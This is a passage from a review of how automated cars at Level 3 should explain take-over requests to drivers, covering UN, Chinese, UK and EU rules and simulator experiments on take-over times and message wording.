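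There is little reason for the car not to explain a planned take-over, such as one at an exit. The exit has been in the car's route since the driver entered the destination, the driver has at least twelve seconds, and the message does not depend on an uncertain reading of the road. Giving only the required minimum makes most sense after a sudden sensor failure, when the car may have no reliable information to add. Roadworks fall in between, since the car may have data on the lane closure but not on where the temporary lanes lead.

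A modest reform would require the car to show a standard symbol for the cause of a take-over request whenever it has identified the cause. This would address the objections about language and reading time, but not the worry about false information. Regulators would want evidence that the symbol improved take-overs before making it compulsory.

### The general UN rules on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only motorway lane keeping, but in June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general. One version is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from features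 that do not. A fallback user, such as a Level 3 driver, must take over on request.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. UN News expected the new rules to take effect sooner, within about a month.

The new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft technical regulation. If that also holds for handovers, the manufacturer will have to justify its own timings and messages.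 It could argue that drivers need to know the reason for a take-over request, or that a chime is enough.

Paragraph 6.2.2.1.4 does not seem to require an explanation, although it could be read that way. It concerns the continuous presentation of information "sufficient to enable a user to take over" the driving, which, read broadly, would include the closed lane and the overtaking car. The drafting group discussed guidance on this paragraph in the spring of 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the examples in the proposed guidance as ambient lighting, indicator lamps and changes in dashboard colour. These can show whether the system is driving, but they can hardly show where the hazard is. The guidance is also meant to explain the rules and creates no new duties.

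The draft guidance is stricter about where the driver looks. It divides the relevant area into zones, including the windscreen, the side windows, each mirror and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the driver may need to have looked at more than one zone. At the lane closure, a manufacturer could therefore require the driver to check the left mirror before the system hands over control. The driver would then be more likely to see the overtaking car, even without a message about it.

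Several participants already want to tighten the rules. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) submitted a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They would:

- suspend entertainment provided by the car when the handover begins
- escalate the warnings if the driver is not re-engaging as expected
- reduce the car's control gradually, and let it take control back if the driver is not controlling the car safely
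- require the driver to have shown an appropriate response before the car counts the driver as "suitably engaged"
- allow an advance notice that a handover is coming, without starting the handover itself.

Regulation 157 already contains the first two of these protections, so their inclusion in the proposals suggests that the general rules are weaker on those points. The advance notice may be the most useful for explanation, because it would give the car time to describe the situation before the driver has to act.

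The same group proposed that if the car abandons a handover, it must promptly tell the driver and give the reason. This is the clearest duty to explain in any of the proposals, but it applies only when a handover ends without the driver in control. The summaries include no duty to give the reason when a handover begins, which is when the driver must choose a manoeuvre.

### China and the United Kingdom

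China does not apply Regulation 157. It issued its own mandatory standard in 2026 and plans to apply it from 1 July 2027. The standard requires a Level 3 system to monitor the driver's ability to take over, according to *工信部：对于L3级自动驾驶系统应具备驾驶人接管能力监测功能*, a Wallstreetcn news report on the industry ministry's announcement. The standard also specifies how the car must signal that the system is ready, active or switching off.

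Manufacturers must also inform users about the level of automation, what the system can and cannot do, how it controls the car and when the user's role changes. Besides the manual, they can use their websites and the car's screens. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the national rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

The Chinese duty to inform is broader than anything in paragraph 6.4 of Regulation 157, but most of it concerns what the driver should learn before setting off. A driver who remembers reading that the system cannot handle roadworks may guess why it is handing over near traffic cones, and could then need less explanation on the road. But the driver cannot learn from advance material about current traffic, such as a car on the left. The ministry's announcement, as reported, mentions no duty to give the reason for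 a particular request.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person who must be ready to take over the "user-in-charge". *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, equates this role with the fallback user and defines it as someone able to take over within a time that suits the activities the system allows. A system that lets people type messages might therefore have to give them longer to take over than one that only lets them listen to music.

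While the car is driving itself, the Act generally protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how it drives. That protection ends when the time for responding to a take-over request runs out. A British driver therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to know how many seconds are left. The Act requires that the user-in-charge be able to perceive the request and have enough time to prepare and take control, but these requirements don't include being told the reason for the request.

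The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales wrote a joint report in preparation for the Act. For take-over requests, they call for a clear signal to more than one of the senses and "sufficient time to gain situational awareness". This comes closer than Regulation 157 to recognising what the driver needs, because it bases the time allowed on how long it takes to understand the road. But the driver must still gain that understanding by looking around, and cannot see some things, such as the cones behind the lorry.

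### Supervised systems and driver readiness

*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers Level 2 systems, leaves the driver responsible throughout, and its introduction calls for "sufficient information to enable the driver to supervise the assistance provided". Oddly, this gives a Level 2 driver, who should already be paying attention, a stronger claim to information than a Level 3 driver who has just stopped watching a film.

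The difference follows from the driver's role. A Level 2 driver has to supervise at all times, whereas Regulation 157 treats a Level 3 driver as someone the car can call on when needed. That approach is sensible before a take-over request but makes less sense in the few seconds after it, when the driver has to catch up on everything a Level 2 driver should already know.

Regulation 171 also describes two limitations that apply equally at Level 3. Driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly detect mental disengagement. Manufacturers must provide educational material, but no regulation can guarantee that drivers read and understand it, which is also a difficulty for the Chinese approach.

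Giving drivers information may not be enough, even when they are supposed to be watching. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* criticises the UN for allowing hands-off Level 2 driving, because people pay less attention as a system becomes more capable.

*Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes readiness as the driver's current ability to safely take over some or all of the driving. It divides readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and the intention to intervene. Part 1 covers only Level 2 and contains no technical requirements, so it imposes no obligations on Level 3 cars.

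The ISO definition is still a useful check on Regulation 157, which tests the driver's availability in some detail but tests engagement only through gaze or head movement. A driver could pass both tests without knowing what to do next.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the people deploying them to interpret their output, does not apply directly to the driving software of a type-approved car. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems from most of the Act's duties if they are in products already regulated by certain older EU laws, including the type-approval rules for motor vehicles. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules.

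Those future rules could include a duty to explain a take-over request, but Article 13 would be a weak model for one. It mainly covers instructions for use, which a person reads in advance. It also protects "deployers", who could include a taxi company, but the Act's definition excludes anyone using an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity, such as driving home from work.

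## Experiments on how long drivers need and how early to tell them

Whether the ten seconds in Regulation 157 are enough depends on how long drivers take. Researchers have measured this many times, almost always in driving simulators. Most recorded take-over time, which is easy to measure. But an explanation has to help the driver work out what is on the road, which is slower and harder to time.

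### Five seconds or seven

The seven-second lead time common in these experiments goes back to a 2013 study. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The participants worked on a visual task on a screen, and the researchers told them the system was flawless and did not need watching.

After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a crash in the drivers' lane. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signalled them to take over. Half had five seconds of lead time and half had seven. The middle lane was free. Another group drove the same road manually and got no warning.

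| Average | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Strongest acceleration in any direction, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration in any direction, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds' warning touched the brake about one second later than drivers given five, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre. The seven-second group also braked less and steered round the crash more often. Three drivers given five seconds stopped completely for no reason or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

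Drivers given seven seconds to take over still did not drive like people who had been driving all along. Their maneuvers were about three times as forceful as those of the manual drivers. Most of those who changed lanes never looked over their shoulder, and Gold and colleagues concluded that a car in the blind spot could have led to accidents in both groups. It is therefore a little odd that seven seconds became the usual setting. The samples were also small, with 13 people in the seven-second group and eight manual drivers after exclusions.

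### The average of 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, one for each experimental condition. Some later papers mistakenly describe these as 520 single take-overs, which understates the amount of data. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

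Many of the studies had tested the same situation with and without some change, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate what each change did.

| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Having had the eyes closed* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s faster |
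| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding something delays a driver's take-over much more than looking at something does. Drivers therefore spend part of the time that could go to an explanation finding somewhere to put their phone.

Urgency had a large effect too. Average take-over time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use spare time to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. If so, the time a driver takes may be longer or shorter than the time needed to take over safely.

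The meta-analysis covers only how quickly drivers take over, and some of the fastest take-overs in the literature involved violent braking or steering. It also uses averages, but the drivers who crash are likely to be the slow ones. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe lead time.

### Control comes back before understanding

*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, by the German insurers' accident research department (UDV), looked at the slower drivers. After a drive with a lot of distraction, 90% of drivers had looked at the road within three to four seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within six to seven, and had switched the automation off within seven to eight. The first glances at the mirror and speedometer took 12 to 15 seconds.

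Some of these drivers were therefore in charge of a car for roughly four to eight seconds without having checked what was behind it. At 95 km/h, a car travels 132 metres in five seconds. UDV found that drivers taking over glanced at the mirror and speedometer up to five seconds later than people driving manually in the same situation, and that not having to put down a phone or tablet would shorten the delay.

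A mirror glance is a rough measure of understanding, since a driver can look in a mirror and take in nothing. But drivers can't notice every relevant vehicle without looking behind, so full awareness takes at least as long as the first mirror glance. In the lane-closure example, that glance would reveal the overtaking car. Drivers look sooner if the situation forces them to. In the BMW simulator, those who changed lanes used the side mirror fairly often, even with five seconds. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, likewise set out to time "full physical and cognitive control", a better measure than the first touch of the brake.

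Time pressure only partly explains why drivers take over quickly and rarely check their mirrors. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 drivers in simulators in London and Loughborough. The car asked them to take over when it came to roadworks or when a traffic jam cleared. There was no crash ahead, and they had 30 seconds and were told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. They still took over in 3.1 to 5.3 seconds on average, depending on what they had been doing. They mostly looked at the road ahead and the speedometer, and rarely at the mirrors.

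Individual times varied widely around the averages, from 0.7 seconds for someone drinking water to 24.4 seconds for someone reading a magazine. Some drivers took over without fully stopping what they were doing. In London, only 12% of those playing Tetris on a hand-held phone had fully stopped and put the phone away, compared with over 90% of magazine readers at both sites.

In Loughborough, 83% of the Tetris players put the phone away. London drivers took over by moving the wheel or a pedal, while Loughborough drivers had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to hand over control. Having to say they are ready may get drivers to put their phones down. But the simulators also differed, and the Loughborough group was small, so this is a guess that should be tested.

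### The same seven seconds in harder situations

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) kept the lead time at seven seconds and set the traffic at 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. In a simulator at Delft, 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 each took over nine times at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway, with a collision blocking the lane ahead. Until the take-over request, the drivers did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty.

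Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They also felt more at risk and wanted more time. The memory task brought them closer to a collision too, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or steered. In the roadworks simulator of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, drivers given lead times of four to ten seconds crashed more than a quarter of the time. Whether a lead time is long enough evidently depends on the situation.

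A second analysis of the same experiment, by Liang and colleagues, used 466 of the 513 take-overs to study what predicts a driver's response. Measures of situation awareness cut the error in predicting the first look at the road by about 10%, while measures of spare mental capacity added no significant improvement. In predicting take-over time, spare capacity cut the error by 12% and situation awareness by 6%. Drivers who took longer also tended to check the side mirrors more, so a design that rewarded only speed would discourage the checks needed for a lane change.

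How long drivers need also depends on the type of hazard. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers take over either for a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or for a crashed vehicle in the left lane. They measured the time from the driver's first input, where take-over time ends, until the driver had halted, changed lanes or got past the hazard. This took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed vehicle. Much of a take-over evidently happens after the first input, which is the moment most studies measure.

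A conversation or an auditory memory task made no significant difference to these durations. Both tasks left the driver's hands and eyes free, so the result does not contradict the meta-analysis. Nor does it show that distraction hardly matters at Level 3, where the driver may be holding a tablet.

### How far to trust the seconds

People in a simulator know that something is going to happen. In the Delft experiment, the automation drove for 30 to 60 seconds before each request, and in the British one for two to four minutes. A real Level 3 driver might be half an hour into a film, and might not have had a request for weeks.

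In the meta-analysis, people were a second faster the second time they took over and half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. The average take-over time of 2.72 seconds is therefore probably too short for a driver who does not expect the request.

The review by Liang and colleagues cites 1,143 take-overs in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. However, the drivers were presumably test drivers watching a prototype, so their times may not apply to someone reading a magazine in the driver's seat.

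It is harder to say how the absence of danger affects drivers. Someone who cannot be hurt may keep playing Tetris when they would drop the phone on a real motorway. They may also panic less and so drive more smoothly. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute times, so the finding that holding a phone slows drivers' responses is much more reliable than the prediction that they will take 2.72 seconds.

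### From seconds to metres to words

The table below uses the old and new speed limits in Regulation 157, 60 and 130 km/h, and the speed halfway between them.

| Speed | Distance in 4 s | Distance in 7 s | Distance in 10 s | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 117 m | 167 m | 35 m |
| 95 km/h | 106 m | 185 m | 264 m | 87 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 253 m | 361 m | 163 m |

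At 130 km/h with four seconds of lead time, a driver who braked firmly the moment the request came would still hit the obstacle.

For an explanation to be usable, everything the driver does has to fit into the lead time:

m + s + d + a ≤ L

Here m is the time spent hearing or reading the message, s the time spent looking at the road, d the time spent deciding, a the time spent acting, and L is the lead time. Acting includes reaching for the controls and carrying out the manoeuvre.

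Suppose the driver decides to stop. Braking steadily from speed v at a deceleration b takes a distance of v²/2b, which the car would have covered in v/2b seconds at its original speed. Stopping at 4 m/s² therefore uses up 2.1 seconds of lead time at 60 km/h, 3.3 at 95 km/h and 4.5 at 130 km/h. Looking, deciding and reaching for the controls are all part of take-over time, so the average of 2.72 seconds can stand in for them. Whatever is left is available for the message. At 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, the number of words is

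2.5 × (L − 2.72 − v/2b)

which gives the following, rounded down:

| Speed | 4 s of lead time | 7 s of lead time | 10 s of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 0 words | 5 words | 12 words |
| 95 km/h | 0 words | 2 words | 9 words |
| 130 km/h | 0 words | 0 words | 6 words |

"Lane closed" just fits at 95 km/h with seven seconds. "Lane closed, car on left" has five words, so it fits at 60 km/h with seven seconds and at any of the three speeds with ten. The spoken request in Azimi and colleagues' experiment had 15 words and would take six seconds, which is too long for any case in the table. It told drivers only to take control and keep driving until the car could resume.

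The table overstates how much time slow drivers have to spare. The slower drivers in the German study took seven seconds to look, decide and reach. With ten seconds of lead time, a driver who takes that long has less than a second to spare at 60 km/h and none at 130 km/h.

In another way the table is too strict, because it assumes that the driver only listens while the message plays. The German drivers needed about three seconds between looking at the road and having their hands and feet in place, and a voice could say seven words in that time. But drivers may not be able to take in seven words about the traffic while looking for somewhere to put a tablet. Most can probably take in part of a message while they get ready to drive, but these experiments did not measure how much.

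Planned events are easier because Regulation 157 adds the braking time to the ten seconds. The braking terms therefore cancel out, and the budget is 18 words at every speed, which is enough for a full sentence.

### Telling the driver earlier

Shortening the message helps only so much, but the car can also give it earlier. For a predictable take-over, such as at the car's exit, it can alert the driver a minute ahead, which at 130 km/h is more than two kilometres. An experiment in the meta-analysis did roughly this with a 60-second countdown, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average. That is one of the slowest results in the literature by the usual measure, but it is desirable when drivers have time to close a laptop and look around first.

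*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review with a similar finding. Drivers took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer at the median without time pressure than with it.

The car can make a sudden take-over request earlier only if another car or the road operator reports the hazard. Some hazards, such as roadworks that appeared on yesterday's map, fall between the planned exit and the sudden obstacle because the car has some evidence of them but cannot yet confirm them.

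For these, the car could first give an advisory warning that requires no action, and then the take-over request. This would suit explanations well, because the car could explain the situation in the first warning, before the driver's time to take over starts running, and give only the command in the second. The driver would have to remember the explanation until the request, so the gap should not be long. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on warning intervals in which drivers preferred seven seconds, while nine seconds led them to pay more attention to their other task.

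The car could also ask the driver to watch the road while it keeps driving. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, with 32 drivers and another 16 in a baseline group. They compared drivers who put their hands on the wheel while watching to drivers who only watched.

A request to monitor lets the driver build up situation awareness without having to steer at the same time. If the problem goes away, the driver can go back to watching a film. But while the driver has to supervise the car, it is a Level 2 car. A driver who takes "please watch the road" as mere advice is relying on a take-over request that is no longer guaranteed. The wording would have to make it very plain that the driver must now supervise the car.

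### Lead times fitted to the driver

The car could give slower drivers more time. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a driver will take and adding a buffer for the manoeuvre. In their experiment, take-overs went best when drivers had five to six seconds left after their first deliberate input.

Everyone in the experiment had seven seconds, so the only drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had responded within about two. They may have driven better because they had more time left, because they were better drivers, or because they had easier traffic. Only an experiment that varied the lead time could separate these explanations.

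The drivers' own wishes are perhaps a better guide. After each take-over, they said how much more or less time they would have liked. The preferred lead time came out at about

0.86 × take-over time + 6.14 seconds

so a driver who needed the average 2.72 seconds would want about 8.5, and one who needed five seconds would want more than ten. From these wishes, Liang and colleagues derived a simple rule: add 6.35 seconds if the predicted take-over time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

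This rule awkwardly gives a lead time of 9.25 seconds to a driver predicted to take 2.9 seconds, but only 8.4 to a slower driver predicted to take 3.1. The rule matched the drivers' wishes better than a fixed seven seconds, with an average error 13% smaller, but they had never driven with it. An adaptive lead time also depends on the hazard being far enough away. If the sensors pick it up four seconds ahead, even a slow driver gets at most four seconds.

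In that case, the car could use the prediction to shorten the message. If it detects a phone in the driver's hand, it might drop the explanation and give only the command. It could still tell a driver who is already looking at the road about the lane. None of these experiments tested this.

### A scent before the sound

An early notice can be a scent instead of speech. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested peppermint in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*. After 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, participants heard a beep signalling them to take over. Each participant was meant to take over under three conditions: with only the beep, with an experimenter cued to spray the scent at the same moment as the beep, and with the experimenter cued three seconds before it.

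Because of technical problems, only 33 of the planned 54 take-overs, from 18 people, were usable. Participants reported noticing the scent in eight of 13 cases when it was sprayed at the same time as the beep, but in only two of eight when it was sprayed earlier. In a pilot test, people had noticed the smell about three seconds after spraying, so the "early" scent, if it reached participants at all, would have reached them at about the same time as the beep.

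Wang and colleagues have far too little data to show whether scent helps, and they do not claim otherwise. Their participants also monitored the road instead of reading or watching something, so they represent distracted Level 3 drivers poorly. The study's useful lesson is that drivers notice a signal some time after the car sends it, and with a slow signal this delay can use up all of the early notice. Scent has two other limits: it lingers, so a driver might not notice a second warning soon after the first, and it cannot indicate which lane is closed.

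### False alarms

The earlier a car gives notice, the more often the notice will be wrong. Suppose half of all reported lane closures clear before the car arrives. A driver who is notified of every closure will put down their book twice for each real take-over, and after a few weeks may start ignoring the notices.

Some evidence supports this worry. Besides the risk that drivers mistake very early requests for false alarms, the review by Liang and colleagues reports a finding that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but about right between 100 and 130 km/h. However, the same review cites a study in which older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The warning time people prefer may well not be the safest, since someone given 45 seconds may spend 35 of them still reading.

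The experiments are least informative about how drivers' responses change over months. Practice made people faster in the laboratory, but this doesn't rule out habituation, because each of the nine requests in the Delft simulator came with a real obstacle and so taught drivers that requests are always genuine. An experiment on habituation would have to give people several notices that turned out to need no action, then observe how they responded to the next one.

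Until someone runs that experiment, early notice is easiest to justify for events that are certain. An exit on the planned route is always there, so telling the driver about it a minute ahead reduces trust very little. For an unconfirmed report of roadworks, a quiet message that the car may need the driver soon seems better than an early take-over request, because the message can turn out to be wrong without teaching the driver to doubt take-over requests.

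## Experiments on what the message says

At the lane closure behind the lorry, the car could name the cause ("roadworks"), the location of a danger ("car on left") or the action to take ("brake"). Researchers usually sort messages into "how", "why" and "what will" instead, but these labels can be misleading. For example, "obstacle ahead" counts as a "why" message, although it also tells the driver where to look.

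Most experiments have asked people what they thought of the messages, and few have compared how well people drove after receiving them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers’ Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, add that earlier research focused more on whether drivers should see or hear the information than on its wording.

### "The car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

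In the best-known experiment, reported in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), a car in a driving simulator braked by itself to avoid an obstacle, with no take-over request. Just before it braked, a voice announced the action ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead") or both.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. They tried to take back control without understanding why it was braking. Drivers who heard only why the car was acting drove better, and people preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings and a higher mental workload.

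A driver can feel a car braking, so announcing it adds little. Explaining why the car is braking is more useful because it lets the driver see that the braking is right and that it is best not to interfere.

The experiment is limited as evidence about Level 3, because the car dealt with the obstacle itself and the driver was meant to be supervising. After a take-over request, the car gives up control and the driver has to find the manoeuvre, so "Obstacle ahead" is only part of what the driver needs to know. The experiment is closer to the case of a Level 3 driver who looks up from a film, feels the car brake and wonders whether to take over without being asked.

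The experiment is also a reason to be careful with opinion studies. Koo and colleagues measured both driving and opinion, and the message that led to the best driving was not the one drivers preferred.

### What the car will do next

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied the same question at Level 3 in *Designing Alert Systems in Takeover Transitions*. Their "why" message gave the reason for the take-over request, and their "what will" message described what the car was about to do. Drivers found the alert easier to use and more useful when it included the "what will" message, with or without the reason. The reason alone made the alert seem less useful.

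This is close to the reverse of what Koo and colleagues found. It also fits poorly with the theoretical argument that a car's plans matter little once it is handing over. One possible explanation is that a Level 3 car keeps driving for several seconds after its request, so a driver who knows it will hold its lane and speed knows there is time to put the tablet down. But people may also give higher ratings to an alert because it sounds complete, and ratings of usefulness cannot separate these explanations.

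*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* describes the result as "potentially" leading to better take-overs, but says there was still no direct evidence that such messages improved situation awareness or performance. Its own experiment tested whether explanations improved situation awareness. In an online survey, 340 US drivers watched six short videos of an automated car doing something puzzling, such as stopping abruptly before a pedestrian crossed from behind a bus. One group got no explanation, and the others got an explanation in one of three lengths, either as text or as text with a voice.

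| Length | What it added in the pedestrian video |
|---|---|
| Short | "Running pedestrian detected" |
| Medium | The pedestrian intends to cross the street |
| Long | "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" |

Each video paused partway through for three questions about what was on the road, what it meant and what might happen next. People with any explanation answered more questions correctly than people with none, but scores did not differ significantly between the three explanation lengths. Trust was highest with the medium explanation, the only one to raise it significantly above the level with no explanation. The medium explanation took more mental effort than the short one.

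The awareness scores should be treated with some caution, because an explanation could give away an answer. One question in the practice video asked which road user was in front of the car, and a viewer who had just read the word "pedestrian" hardly needed to look. The participants also weren't driving and had no film or game to put aside. Still, if people watching a video at leisure learned no more from the long explanation than from the short one, there is little reason to expect that a hurried driver would.

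### A reason that fills the lead time

In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of giving a reason from the effect of giving early notice. In their simulator, 23 people aged 21 to 29 played a number game on a tablet while the car drove towards a construction zone. Each scenario also included a hazardous road user, such as a reckless driver or a lorry with an unsecured load.

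A beep 15 seconds before the zone signaled participants to take over. In two of the four conditions, a voice also spoke 15 seconds before the beep. Each participant experienced every condition once, then ranked all four.

| What the driver heard | Felt time pressure (20-point scale) | Average rank (1 = best, 4 = worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 6.57 | 3.61 |
| Beep, then the reason | 5.53 | 2.83 |
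| Early notice, then the beep | 2.48 | 1.87 |
| Early notice with the reason, then the beep | 5.35 | 1.70 |

Participants liked early notice much more than they liked reasons. Adding early notice to the beep improved the average rank by 1.74 places. Adding a reason to the notice improved it by only 0.17 more, which could easily be due to chance. A beep followed immediately by a reason did not rank significantly better than the beep alone.

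Wiehr and colleagues report that participants felt more time pressure with only a beep than in the other three conditions. The averages suggest a slightly different pattern, in which early notice alone lowered the pressure and adding the reason brought most of it back. This is only a hint, because the study had 23 participants instead of the planned 48 after the university closed during the pandemic. Trust in the car did not differ significantly between the conditions.

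The wording probably explains much of the result. One message described an erratic red car that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and only then told the participant to take over before the construction zone. The English version has 35 words, which would take 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Participants heard it in German, so the exact time will have differed, but a message that long would fill nearly all the time between the beep and the construction zone.

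One participant understood the beep but said, "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Even with early notice, eight people said the message that gave the reason took too long or contained too much information. Wiehr and colleagues suspect that drivers may also try to check whether an explanation is true, which takes attention away from the handover.

So the experiment is good evidence against giving this explanation at this moment, but much weaker evidence against giving reasons in general, since "erratic car ahead" would take just over a second. Whether the other driver is ill or drunk makes no difference to what the participant should do, so that part would fail a value-of-information test however short it was. The researchers did not report how well anyone drove, so we don't know whether the distracted participants also took over badly.

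### Naming where the danger is

Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021) argue in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* for messages about location. They compare the ideal system to a friendly co-driver who directs the driver's eyes to the road users that matter, including any that are hidden or that the driver has missed.

They also want the system to make clear what each fact means for the driver's next action. For instance, if there is an obstacle 100 metres ahead and dense traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the driver has to slow down and stop. They ask whether separate facts are enough, or whether the system should order them so that the driver first checks the vehicle in front and then watches a fast car coming up from behind.

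The order could matter a lot at the lane closure, where the danger is the overtaking car for about five seconds and then the cones. But the paper is a research proposal with no participants. It suggests comparing drivers' gaze and driving after a take-over with those of a group that gets no help, which would be the right experiment.

Sun and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. Their 41 drivers each took over 32 times in the roadworks scenario. Half of the alerts contained only the words "Please take over". The other half also gave the risk: "Take over. Road construction ahead. Be aware of vehicles behind you." The longer message gives a cause and, loosely, a location.

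The experiment tested every alert at every lead time (four, six, eight and ten seconds), with 164 take-overs for each combination. That is enough to check whether a message that helps at ten seconds does harm at four, as the value-of-information test predicts.

Sun and colleagues do not report how many crashes followed each prompt, and they leave the effects of the prompts to future work. They did compare how well their model's estimates of a driver's state matched eye movements under the different alerts. The match varied more between alerts than between lead times, but not significantly, and it does not measure safety.

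A simple count of crashes for each prompt would be more informative than most of the ratings that researchers have published. With 656 take-overs per prompt and a crash in more than a quarter of them, a difference of about five percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. This is a rough figure, since it treats each driver's 32 take-overs as independent.

The paper describes one crash of the kind that a location message might prevent. The driver had eight seconds of lead time and braked about one second after the prompt, 190 metres before the roadworks. About 100 metres later, the driver began to change lanes and collided with a vehicle coming up from behind in the new lane. The take-over was quick by the usual measure, but the driver needed to know about the vehicle behind. The paper does not specify which prompt this driver received.

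The longer prompt has two weaknesses. First, its 11 words would take 4.4 seconds to say, longer than the shortest lead time in the experiment. Putting "Take over" first helps, because the driver can start doing that while the rest plays. Second, "vehicles behind you" does not specify a lane. In traffic there are nearly always vehicles behind, so the driver still has to check the mirrors to learn anything useful.

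### Naming the action

A command can be the shortest message, and there is some evidence that it improves driving. Wiehr and colleagues cite an experiment in which early sounds and images explaining a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and a longer time to collision. The early timing may have mattered as much as the content.

Drivers may be less likely to obey a command when they are rushed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, hurried participants as a group leaned towards the cautious choice whatever the car advised. If drivers behave like this on the road, a "brake" command mostly matches what they would have done anyway, and they are most likely to ignore "keep going", even when it is correct.

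A command is also harder for the driver to check than a statement of fact. A driver who hears "car on left" can glance at the mirror, but one who hears "move left" has to work out what situation the command is based on, or trust it.

### Explanations before the drive and after the take-over

An explanation that the driver hears when nothing is happening takes up no lead time. Körber, Bengler and Prasch (2017), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, studied explanations given after the take-over. Forty people each experienced three take-overs in a simulator, some with more obvious causes than others. Half of the participants were told the reason for the request.

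According to the summary in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, the explanations improved people's understanding of how the system behaved, and neither trust nor acceptance fell. Körber and colleagues focused on trust and acceptance, so their experiment does not show whether people who understood one take-over handled the next one better.

They plausibly would, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems, because a Level 3 driver who has learned that cones cause take-over requests will not see the cones while watching a film. The knowledge might help more by allowing the next message to be shorter, perhaps just the word "roadworks".

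After the event, the car can also give explanations that would not help the driver during the seven seconds of lead time, such as why it rejected another manoeuvre. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reports an earlier finding that people understood an automated car best when it explained why it had not done something else. After the lane closure, the car could explain that it did not change lanes itself because it could not interpret the temporary layout.

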